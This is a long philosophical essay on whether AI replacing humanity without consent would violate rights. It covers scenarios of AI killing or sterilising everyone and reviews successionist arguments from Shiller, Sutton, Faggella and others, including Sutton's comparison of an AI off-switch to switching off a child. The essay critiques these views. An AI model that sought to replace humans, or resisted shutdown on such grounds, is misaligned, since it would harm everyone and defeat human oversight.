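# Involuntary human extinction through AI replacement: whether it would violate rights, and how its harms could be weighed

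## What involuntary replacement means, and what a rights violation is

Involuntary human extinction through AI replacement is a hypothetical outcome in which humans cease to exist, against their will or without their valid consent, and artificial beings take over the world and its resources. Some philosophers and technologists hold that humanity should, or may, give way to artificial beings (usually called successors) if those beings would have better lives. This view raises the questions of whether replacing people without their consent would violate anyone's rights, and how the deaths and suffering of the transition compare with the claimed benefits of the world that follows.

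The ethics of human extinction is a young subject. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) recounts in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that almost nobody in the West thought extinction possible until the nineteenth century. According to the doctrine of the Great Chain of Being, no kind of creature could disappear from a perfect creation, and Christian teaching promised a different ending. Philosophers have explored a range of views systematically only since about 2015. In the same years, according to Torres, the idea that humanity's future is digital rather than biological became widespread in the technology industry. Torres criticizes this idea and gives examples of it, but does not count its supporters. In one example, from *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel in an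 interview whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, but when pressed he said that it should survive.

### Five ways it could happen

Replacement need not involve killing, and the rights at stake depend heavily on the route. Five cases cover most of the range.

1. AI kills everyone. An AI system, acting by itself or on someone's orders, kills all living people, and artificial beings then run the planet.
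2. AI or its owners prevent births by force. They sterilise the population, say, and kill no one. The last people die of old age.
3. People lose land, energy and income to AI. Nobody attacks them, but machines outbid them for what they need to live and raise children, and they die out.
4. AI persuades everyone to have no children. It uses argument alone, everyone agrees, and within about 120 years the last person has died.
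5. People freely choose artificial heirs. Over several generations they have fewer children and build more machines, until only the machines are left.

Cases 1 and 2 are involuntary on any reading. Case 3 is open to dispute. Nobody in it agrees to die out, but each land sale and job loss may come about through an ordinary bargain, so it is unclear whether anyone has done something to these people that they were entitled to refuse. Case 4 is disputed because everyone says yes, but to an adviser that may argue far better than they can, and philosophers disagree about what makes consent valid. Case 5 is a useful comparison because it is voluntary as described, though it stays voluntary only while everyone goes along. If one family wants to continue and the rest stop its births or take its land, case 5 becomes case 2 or case 3 for that family.

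### Extinction of what?

Biologists declare a species extinct when its last member has died. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes this as the simplest definition of human extinction, so that humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. All five cases end in extinction by this standard.

Many writers on the long-term future use "human" and "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are another species or non-biological. A being has moral status if its interests or rights matter in themselves. Toby Ord, in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent that people may one day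 give rise to.

These definitions have an odd consequence for case 1. If an AI system kills every person on Earth and then runs the planet, humanity in Bostrom's sense has survived, because the system is intelligent and originated on Earth. In Greaves and MacAskill's sense, humanity has survived only if the machines count as our descendants and have a moral status comparable to ours. If they meet both conditions, the killing of eight billion people does not count as human extinction.

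*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently, from final extinction, in which our species disappears and leaves no successor. Normative extinction is a future in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Case 1 is terminal but not final extinction, because the AI that did the killing remains as a successor. If that AI is not conscious, Case 1 is also normative extinction.

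Torres uses these terms to accuse many people who warn about human extinction of wanting to avoid the final and normative kinds while not minding the terminal kind. The accusation fits the wide definitions better than it fits some of the people who use them. Greaves and MacAskill class AI takeover as a "non-extinction" future, even when the AI eliminates human beings. They do so because such an AI might settle other star systems with an enormous artificial workforce, so the number of beings with moral status need not fall. But they also list takeover among the catastrophes that society should spend money to prevent. A person can refuse to call case 1 human extinction and still think it dreadful. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, avoids the confusion by treating "existential risk" as a related but separate term, which covers threats to Earth-originating intelligent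 life and its potential.

Finneron-Burns finds the species definition too simple and the wide ones too inclusive. She imagines three cases: a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can just survive and reproduce but can't rebuild the population, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and every life becomes wretched. People remain in all three, but she thinks humanity has ended, because what was valuable about it is gone. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity also ends if AI replaces people, even if the AI can do everything people can. To explain why the bodies matter, she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the first point of view, it may not matter which species makes the scientific discoveries, but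 people feel a kinship with their own kind. A defender of successors could answer that this kinship explains why people would mind being replaced but doesn't show that they would be right to resist a better world because of it.

The species definition is the most useful for questions about rights, although the choice of definition makes little difference to the answers. If an AI kills a person, that person has lost their life whether or not the AI counts as "human". The two survivors of Finneron-Burns's catastrophe keep whatever rights they had before it, even if humanity in her sense has ended. It is clearer to use "human extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, and to ask separately whether there are successors and what their lives are worth.

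### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of extinction, called Going Extinct, from the state that follows, called Being Extinct, and illustrates the difference with two people who agree that a pandemic that ended humanity would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would now never live, and may consider that a much larger loss. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, which is more than 60,000 for each person alive today. The figure doesn't change the first person's view, because they think never existing harms nobody.

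The best-known version of this disagreement comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war without survivors rules out all future generations. He and his opponents therefore disagree about whether extinction makes the second war much worse than its additional deaths alone would.

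Parfit's war leaves an empty world, whereas replacement leaves successors. If their lives have the kind of value that Parfit feared losing, the additional loss when the last humans die may be much smaller than in the war, or there may even be a gain. If the successors feel nothing, the loss may be as great as in the war. So anyone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because of being extinct has to find out what the successors are like before judging case 1. Someone who considers only going extinct can already judge it from what happens to the people alive at the time.

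The distinction also separates cases that have the same outcome. Cases 1 and 4 both lead to a planet of machines without people, so if the machines are alike, the state of being extinct is the same. But the processes differ greatly. In case 1 billions of people die early, whereas in case 4 the persuasion shortens no one's life, although the last generation might well have a lonely old age.

### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

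Whether an outcome is bad is a separate question from whether anyone acted wrongly. An asteroid that killed everyone would be terrible, but nobody would have acted wrongly unless someone could have stopped it. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others produces the better outcome on a simple count of lives, but most people think the surgeon has done wrong. Philosophers call claims about the value of outcomes axiological and claims about what one ought to do deontic. Greaves and MacAskill keep them apart for this reason. They first argue that effects on the far future matter most to the value of our options, then argue separately that these effects also matter most to what we ought to do.

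Arguments for replacement often begin from the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. On that view, a planet of very happy machines could be better than a planet of people. Concluding that someone may carry out case 1 requires a further premise, roughly that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. People who believe in rights generally reject that premise. But they need a separate argument to show that the machine world is worse than ours, because that doesn't follow from the killing being wrong.

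In case 4, the two kinds of judgement can differ in the opposite direction. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest imaginable crime from a utilitarian point of view. But if everyone has refused freely, it is hard to name anyone whose rights the refusal infringes.

### Rights, consent and violation

A claim-right is a right that places a duty on someone else. In the standard analysis, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave in 1913, A has a claim against B that B should do something if, and only if, B owes A a duty to do it. Because the duty is owed to A, B wrongs A by failing in it, and A has a complaint that a bystander does not have. A liberty, by contrast, is only the absence of a duty. Someone at liberty to have children does nothing wrong by having them, but that liberty does not oblige other people not to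 sterilise them, as a claim would.

In case 1, each of the roughly eight billion people alive has a claim not to be killed, whether or not the species also has a claim. Each claim requires someone who owes the corresponding duty. If an AI system cannot owe duties, then it does not itself violate rights when it kills, just as a tiger does not, and any complaint must be against the people who built, released or directed it.

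Claim-rights may be negative or positive. A negative right requires others to refrain from something, such as killing or sterilising the right-holder, while a positive right requires them to provide something, such as food or rescue. Case 1 infringes a negative right, and the people who could have stopped the AI but did nothing may also have failed in a positive duty of protection. Case 3 is harder because much of it seems to rest on positive rights, whose extent is far more controversial. If nobody took anything from the people who died out, their complaint has to be that others had a duty to provide them with the means to live and did not.

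A right-holder can usually waive a claim by consenting. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut, so the surgeon infringes no right by cutting. Only the holder, or someone with authority to act for the holder, can waive the claim. In case 1 no one has waived anything. A referendum would not settle the matter either. If 99% of the world's population voted to let AI kill everybody, about 80 million people would have voted to live, and the majority has no obvious power to waive their claims for them. Some philosophers doubt that even a willing person can waive the right to life. Most of the disagreement about cases 4 and 5 is over whether people have validly consented.

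Acting against a right that nobody has waived is not always wrong. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by bringing about what the right-holder had a right should not come about, and violates it if doing so is wrong. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of its owner, who is out of town. Breaking open the box infringes the owner's property rights, but does not violate them if saving the child justifies it. The owner still has those rights, which is why it makes sense to think that the owner should be compensated.

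Case 1 plainly infringes the rights of every person killed. It also violates those rights unless something could justify the killing, and the most likely candidate is the value of the successors' future. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* formulates the Stakes Principle, which would make such a justification easier. It holds that when enough value is at stake, moral constraints tend to become insignificant and one ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it.

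A justification must also account for how stringent a right is, meaning how much it takes to override it. A right not to be killed is more stringent than a right to a box of medicine. Stringency may depend on who holds the right as well as on what it is a right to. Floris (2026) argues that longtermists who believe in rights must regard distant future people as already having rights, but weaker ones than present people have, other things being equal. If future artificial persons belong in the same category, their claims could not offset those of living people one for one.

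Finally, "human rights" can mean moral rights or legal rights. People have moral human rights simply because they are human, whatever their governments have enacted. Legal human rights exist because a treaty, constitution or statute confers them, and they bind only the parties that the law covers, which under human rights treaties are chiefly states. Case 1 would infringe the moral right to life regardless of a country's laws. Even under excellent laws, the legal right would be useful only beforehand, as a ground for stopping the people responsible, because afterwards there would be no claimant and no court.

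## The argument that humanity should give way to artificial successors

Derek Shiller gives the best-known philosophical defence of replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once people can make artificial creatures with much better lives than their own, the decent thing for humanity to do is arrange its own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. He does not defend doing this by force. Other supporters of artificial successors appeal to evolution, to kinship between people and their machines, or to the value of consciousness in the universe, and they generally say less about consent than Shiller does.

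### Shiller's premises

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human lives are a long way from the best lives possible.
2. People will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives come much closer.
3. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and would do more good if people spent them on artificial creatures than on human beings.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
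5. Having artificial rather than natural offspring would not harm the people alive at the time too much.

Shiller concludes that when such creatures become possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for creating and sustaining them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He finds it about as plausible that people should go further and eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

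Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, such as creativity, the capacity for happiness, or free will in whatever sense humans have it. The most disputed of these traits is consciousness, for which he offers only a short argument in a footnote. He argues that engineers are copying the main functions of neurons with growing success, so a creature built from artificial neurons in the right arrangement should act as people do. He concedes that whether it would also have experiences is debatable, but thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe it would.

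He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. People therefore age and fall ill, want things they can't have, give in to temptation and treat one another cruelly. This explains where the vices came from, but it is weaker evidence that engineers could avoid them. A machine that learned how to behave from human examples might pick up cruelty and prejudice without having evolved.

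Shiller compares his fourth premise to the principle of procreative beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for medical choices about reproduction. According to Savulescu, parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks this principle favours the artificial child, and he considers it morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. He uses his own principle instead because it covers every later generation as well as the next. A utopia that lasted forever would give people a much stronger reason to switch than one generation of happier children.

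The comparison with parents is limited, because a couple who choose one embryo over another leave other couples free to choose differently, whereas humanity would die out only if everyone stopped having biological children. A principle about what each couple should do doesn't settle what others may do about a couple who refuse.

### From not harming future people to making better ones

Shiller derives his fourth premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which many people already accept. It forbids people to improve their own lives if this makes the lives of future generations worse by a far greater amount, even if the choice affects who will be born. Large choices usually do affect this. If a society keeps burning coal, couples will meet and conceive at different times than if it had stopped, and after a century or two the population may consist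 entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed. So long as their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the coal made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the coal, as the principle implies.

Shiller then asks how anyone could accept a duty not to harm future people while rejecting a duty to benefit them. One answer is that harming is something people do, whereas failing to benefit is something they merely allow. He finds this distinction highly suspect and thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. That difference can't distinguish between his two principles, because neither concerns intentions.

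Another answer is that people must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. Shiller replies that choices about the distant future rarely do either to any particular person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one policy leads to a population whose well-being is 60 and another leads to a different population at 80. Choosing the first policy doesn't lower anyone's well-being from 80 to 60. If that choice is wrong, the reason seems to be that 60 is less than 80, and people then have the same reason to choose 80 whether they call it avoiding a harm or conferring a benefit. Shiller adds that a duty only to avoid harm would forbid too much. Most major policies do some serious damage in the far future, so people could adopt hardly any of them unless their benefits also counted.

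These are reasonable replies to the distinctions Shiller discusses, but another explanation of why burning the coal is wrong doesn't lead to his conclusion. Each generation may owe later ones a decent minimum, such as a stable climate and enough to eat. If so, the polluters act wrongly because they leave people below that minimum, whoever those people turn out to be. The gap between 60 and 80 matters only if 60 is too low. If a person born in 2150 has a good human life, this duty has been met, and the parents have wronged nobody by not making a happier machine instead. Someone could accept this duty, and agree with most of the judgments about cases that make the nonmaleficence principle attractive, without thinking that people must fill the world with the best possible beings.

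The argument from mixed consequences also fails to establish a duty to benefit. A good effect can justify a harm even if nobody has a duty to produce that effect. For example, a surgeon is justified in removing a kidney from a healthy donor who agrees to it because the transplant helps the recipient, but nobody has a duty to donate.

Shiller's reasoning is harder to resist for people who want humanity to continue because future people would benefit. The philosopher Richard Kraut defends a presumption of this kind. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) reports Timothy Murphy's objection that this presumption could allow for human extinction. If we could give our descendants greater goods by moving them away from human nature, the same concern for benefits would favour doing so.

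### Objections and replies

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make human lives better. Someone who always got what they wanted immediately might live a happy but meaningless life, and overcoming an obstacle may be worth little unless there was a chance of failing. He accepts this, but doubts that humans have just the right amount of misery. People don't think themselves lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If some flaws do improve a life, designers could include them by making creatures that die, have gambling problems or mostly fail to find love.

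People could also try to perfect themselves through medicine and genetic engineering, but Shiller expects that building artificial successors from scratch would be easier. Human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, he argues, and many human faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. That forecast could prove wrong, but he also argues, independently of it, that even perfected humans would need food and space, and that farming to feed people already takes up much of the Earth's surface.

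Shiller last considers the objection that humans, like pandas and blue whales, are worth preserving for the sake of diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, since people share much the same bodies, goals and interests. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives to make the world more varied. If the species does have value of its own, he thinks a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it. This last reply concedes a good deal, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities remained. The thesis would then be only a claim about how large a share of the world's resources people should have.

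Shiller allows readers to treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion casts doubt on its premises. He sees three natural objections. The first is that people cannot create artificial minds, or could never know they had done so. He calls this very reasonable, especially in the second form, but precarious, because better knowledge of minds could remove the doubt and leave the moral question in place. The second is that humans have a value which nothing can easily replace. Naturalness is an obvious candidate, since nobody can design a product of undirected natural forces, but he considers it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. The third is that we owe little to future generations, which he regards as an extreme view with few adherents. But a sceptic needs only the weaker claim that we owe future people a good world and do not owe anyone the creation of better beings.

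He also suspects that people resist the conclusion because they are attached to their own species, an attachment he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison is weakest before any artificial successors exist, because racial bias wrongs the people it disfavours, whereas a decision not to create successors leaves none to be wronged. If the machines already existed and people denied them resources merely because they were machines, the charge of bias would be much more serious.

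### What Shiller rules out

Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would end through generational replacement, or through a gradual decline in which each generation was much smaller than the one before. He writes that he is not calling for suicide or justifying forcing extinction on living people. He thinks the last people need not despair, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty. Humanity may do nothing wrong by carrying on, and a right to reproductive autonomy may give parents the final choice about what kind of children to have.

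So the best-known defence of replacement does not cover involuntary replacement. Of the five routes described earlier, Shiller supports the one in which people freely choose artificial heirs (case 5), and perhaps the one in which AI persuades them to stop having children (case 4). He does not support killing everyone or mass sterilisation.

His premises alone do not secure these limits. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the loss to living people is comparatively low, but this condition may not rule out mass killing, because the loss could be judged relative to the benefit. Shiller thinks that the benefits of a perpetual utopia would keep accruing, and a loss that is ruinous for one generation may look small beside gains spread over ten thousand generations. The unwilling are therefore protected by his refusal to endorse force and by the possible right to reproductive autonomy,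 neither of which he derives from the argument. Someone who accepted all five premises and also believed that enough value overrides rights could defend sterilising people who refused.

Respecting the limits would also make extinction unlikely. Humanity would survive if even a few communities kept having children, and under those limits everyone else would have to let them.

### Artificial children and inevitability

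Other defences of succession treat AI systems as humanity's offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that genes had spent four billion years in an arms race and had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that would replace us. He thought people should welcome this because their mind children would flourish. Moravec does not discuss consent in this passage. He presents replacement as the outcome of an evolutionary process that no one chooses or can refuse.

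Richard Sutton is the most prominent scientist to argue this way today. He helped develop reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. He gave a talk on AI succession in 2023, and Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2023) summed up his position as "It's not Us VS The Machines, it's Us THEN The Machines". Truthdig quotes Sutton as accepting that AI might "displace us from existence" and saying that "we should not resist" succession. If Sutton means this literally, he tolerates succession without consent, because he thinks people who object should give way.

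He sounded different in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable because no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to be proud of this transition, and said that they can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring or as something alien. But he said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

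The four reasons, if true, support a prediction about power. They do not show that humans will die out, since a less powerful species can survive alongside a more powerful one, or that succession would be good. Sutton himself said that bad outcomes are possible. His first reason also makes consent harder to obtain, because if nobody can speak for humanity about how to run the world, nobody can agree on its behalf to give the world away. His advice not to resist is consistent with his wish for voluntary change only while people are willing. If someone wants to resist, Sutton has to give up either the advice or the wish.

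Sutton's remarks to the writer David A. Price leave the matter unclear. In October 2025, Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quoted an essay in which Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. He also compared AI to a child and asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. Price calls people who take this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

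The comparison with children supports less than Sutton wants, because although parents expect their children to outlive them and inherit from them, the children have no right to kill them for the inheritance. Patel made the related point in the interview that even if the successors count as part of humanity, people may reasonably worry about what they will do, just as anyone would worry on learning that the next human generation would be Nazis.

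Some people expect humanity to lose control to AI but don't want it to. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who thought that superintelligence was now unstoppable and that an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, would rule everyone. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. He was talking about a permanent loss of power, not extinction, but his attitude still bears on Sutton's argument because people who have stopped resisting something they believe they can't prevent have not consented to it.

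### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his case on the value of consciousness. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, we should let it.

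Faggella does not welcome every possible successor. In *Robin Hanson*, a podcast episode with the economist of that name, he describes the aim of his series as working out how to define and create a worthy one. Robert Wright's interview with him, *AI After Us* (2026), also covers succession scenarios to avoid. But "worthy" is a test of the successor's qualities, and the people it replaces could object to even the most admirable candidate. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who used to hold a similar view, understands Faggella to mean that humanity has a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Stepping aside suggests a voluntary act, but in these statements Faggella does not say what should happen to people who refuse.

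Some guests were more explicit. At drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Neither man's view requires the consent of the people who would not survive. The researcher's reason is also a poor one, because a library preserves human writing too, and few people would accept a surviving library as compensation for everyone's death.

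Samuel describes related views in the technology industry. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, wants to help what he sees as the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. According to Samuel, he would do so even if it harmed humanity. This view, too, ignores consent. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This directly answers Faggella's appeal to the universe, but it is a weaker reply to Shiller, because the artificial successors he describes would have lives that were valuable to them.

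By autumn 2026 Musk appeared to have moved closer to Page's view. On 5 October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The metaphor suggests that humanity's role ends once the machines are running, but Musk did not say what would happen to humans or whether anyone would seek their consent.

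### Successors as a rescue

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça want artificial successors for nearly the opposite reason to Shiller's. They hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved from extinction. If a slow threat such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses were about to end the species anyway, they would try to save part of that value by building humanoid robots that learn humanity's best characteristics by imitation. People could also keep some robots ready in case of a sudden disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça require the successors to be at least conscious or rational, so they could accept a rational successor that felt nothing, while Shiller could not, because his argument depends on the successors having better lives.

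Consent to extinction is hardly at issue here, because nobody chooses the disaster and the successors take nothing from people who would otherwise have lived. But somebody has to decide which human characteristics to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça expect disagreement that no democratic procedure could resolve in the time available, and they suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose, because they think it could consider all the relevant data without bias. The disagreement would remain, though, because whoever builds the algorithm must first decide what counts as relevant and whether, for example, ambition is one of our best qualities or one of our worst. Shiller's argument has the same problem, because he assumes that "we" will choose the successors' traits but doesn't say who "we" are.

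Lavazza and Vilaça also consider the possibility that a superintelligent AI destroys humanity before the robots are ready. They suggest that the AI might itself count as a "super-successor", because humans created and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have both good and bad descendants. The comparison allows that something of value might survive the killing, but it does not excuse the killing.

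### The dispute over "successionism"

Samuel uses "AI successionists" for people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a much wider outlook. Many people in Silicon Valley reject a takeover by autonomous machines but hope that humans will turn themselves into something else, by merging with AI or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and argues that both want posthuman beings to replace *Homo sapiens*, disagreeing only about whether those beings should be transformed humans or new creations.

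Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of Torres's examples. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote that humans could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. Musk later described the first outcome as a success, but Altman presented it as the alternative to a successful merge. More recently, Altman has said that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people and "not entities to replace them".

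Torres also recognises a "coexistence view", whose supporters want posthuman beings to exist but not to replace us. Torres thinks this is implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that they wanted. This prediction doesn't show that people who hold the coexistence view favour extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres includes him among the pro-extinctionists while granting that he would probably never publicly say that our species should die out. But Amodei could be badly wrong about where the technology will lead without wanting humanity to go extinct.

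The objection is stronger as a warning about consent. People who upload their minds consent only for themselves, so a neighbour who prefers to stay biological is in the same position as the family in case 5 that wants to continue. Forcing that neighbour out would be involuntary replacement even if every posthuman involved had once been a human who volunteered to upload.

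## The right not to be killed, and whether better successors could replace people

Shiller does not propose forcing extinction on anyone, but his premises don't explain why force would be wrong. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be killed. The following argument applies that right to case 1, in which an AI system kills everyone and artificial beings then run the planet.

1. Each person has a claim not to be killed.
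2. Almost no one has waived or forfeited that claim.
3. Killing everyone infringes every claim that people still hold.
4. Creating other beings, however happy, does not compensate the people who die.
5. So killing everyone violates the right of each of these people, unless something justifies it.

This conclusion doesn't settle whether a large enough benefit could justify the killing, or who would have violated the right if the killer were a machine. But it means that any justification must address about eight billion separate complaints.

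Few people deny that people have a claim not to be killed, but philosophers disagree about why. If killing were wrong only because it hurts and frightens people, a sufficiently capable AI could kill them without wronging them. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) considers a superintelligence that kills everybody in an instant, without warning and perhaps without any suffering.

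### What grounds the claim

On interest accounts, killing wrongs people because of what they lose. Don Marquis gave the best-known version, in which the victim loses a future of value, meaning the experiences, projects and relationships the rest of their life would have contained. Pain and fear make a killing worse, but someone killed painlessly in their sleep loses just as much of this future, so the main wrong remains.

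An interest account also seems to make some murders worse than others, because a 20-year-old usually has more to lose than a 90-year-old. Many people reject this implication. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that most people think it as heinous to murder a depressive, disabled misanthrope in their eighties as to murder anyone younger or healthier. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this view the Equal Wrongness Thesis, which holds that the objection to killing a person doesn't vary with the harm to the victim, or with the victim's age, intelligence or popularity. Karhu rejects the thesis. The dispute matters for replacement because, if the size of the loss determines the strength of the claim to life, an artificial person with a thousand blissful years ahead would have a much stronger claim than any human being.

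Respect accounts fit the Equal Wrongness Thesis better. On these accounts, people have the authority to decide whether to continue or end their own lives, and a killer takes that decision away and treats the victim as something at the killer's disposal. That authority doesn't shrink with age. Di Nucci (2014), in *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, discusses a simpler related idea, the liberal view, on which killing is wrong if and only if the victim does not want to be killed. Instant, unforeseen killing is then fully wrong, since people don't stop wanting to live when they fall asleep. The view is less plausible for babies, who have no opinion about living, and for people whose wish to die comes from a passing depression. Di Nucci thinks basic versions of the liberal view and of Marquis's account do better than their rivals, but that neither is satisfactory. For case 1, it may be enough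 that both count killing a healthy adult who wants to live as wrong, and that Marquis's account also covers babies.

Interest accounts have a further weakness. If killing is wrong because it removes good things from the world, perhaps someone else's good things could make up for it. John Rawls and Robert Nozick both resisted this reasoning by appealing to the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly put up with a dentist's drill today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so fail to take seriously "the distinction between persons". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick concluded that because no larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain, rights are side constraints, which limit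 what anyone may do to a person even when violating them would do more good. In case 1, the successors would have the happiness, and the people killed would get none of it, however gently they were killed.

The utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, replies that a utilitarian can take the distinction between people seriously. He imagines a woman who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. If she is as indifferent to which one she saves as she would be to getting a $20 bill or two tens, she is treating them as interchangeable, and Chappell agrees that this is perverse. But a utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a separate end, and will then feel torn. Unlike spending $5 to earn $10, harming one person to give another a greater benefit leaves something to regret.

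Seth Lazar objected that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do and has nothing to do with attitudes. In his view, we ought not to assume that a benefit to one person can cancel an equal loss to another. Chappell (2018) replied that he agrees with this last point and that it is central to his own account.

Chappell's utilitarian would still kill someone for the sake of a sufficiently happy replacement, though with regret. So people's separateness alone doesn't give them a right not to be killed, and Nozick has to add that nobody is available for other people's use. The premise about compensation doesn't need that addition. Chappell concedes that a benefit to one person can outweigh another's loss but can't cancel it, and if so, the successors' happiness wouldn't compensate the victims. Chappell and Nozick disagree about whether killing them could still be right.

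### Whether death harms anyone

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once it is present we no longer exist. If he was right, painless killing doesn't harm the victim, and Marquis's explanation of why killing is wrong seems to fail. Torres points out that this could determine how people judge instant extinction if they think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Those who reject Epicurus's argument will find instant extinction very bad, while those who accept it may find nothing bad in instant extinction.

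The usual reply is the deprivation account. As McClure states it, dying can be bad for us because it can prevent us from having well-being that we would otherwise have had, and having it would have been better for us. A woman who dies at 40 instead of 80 has had a worse life than she would have had, even if she is in no bad condition afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) discusses at length the resulting puzzle of when her death makes her worse off. One answer is that no date is needed because the comparison is between two whole lives.

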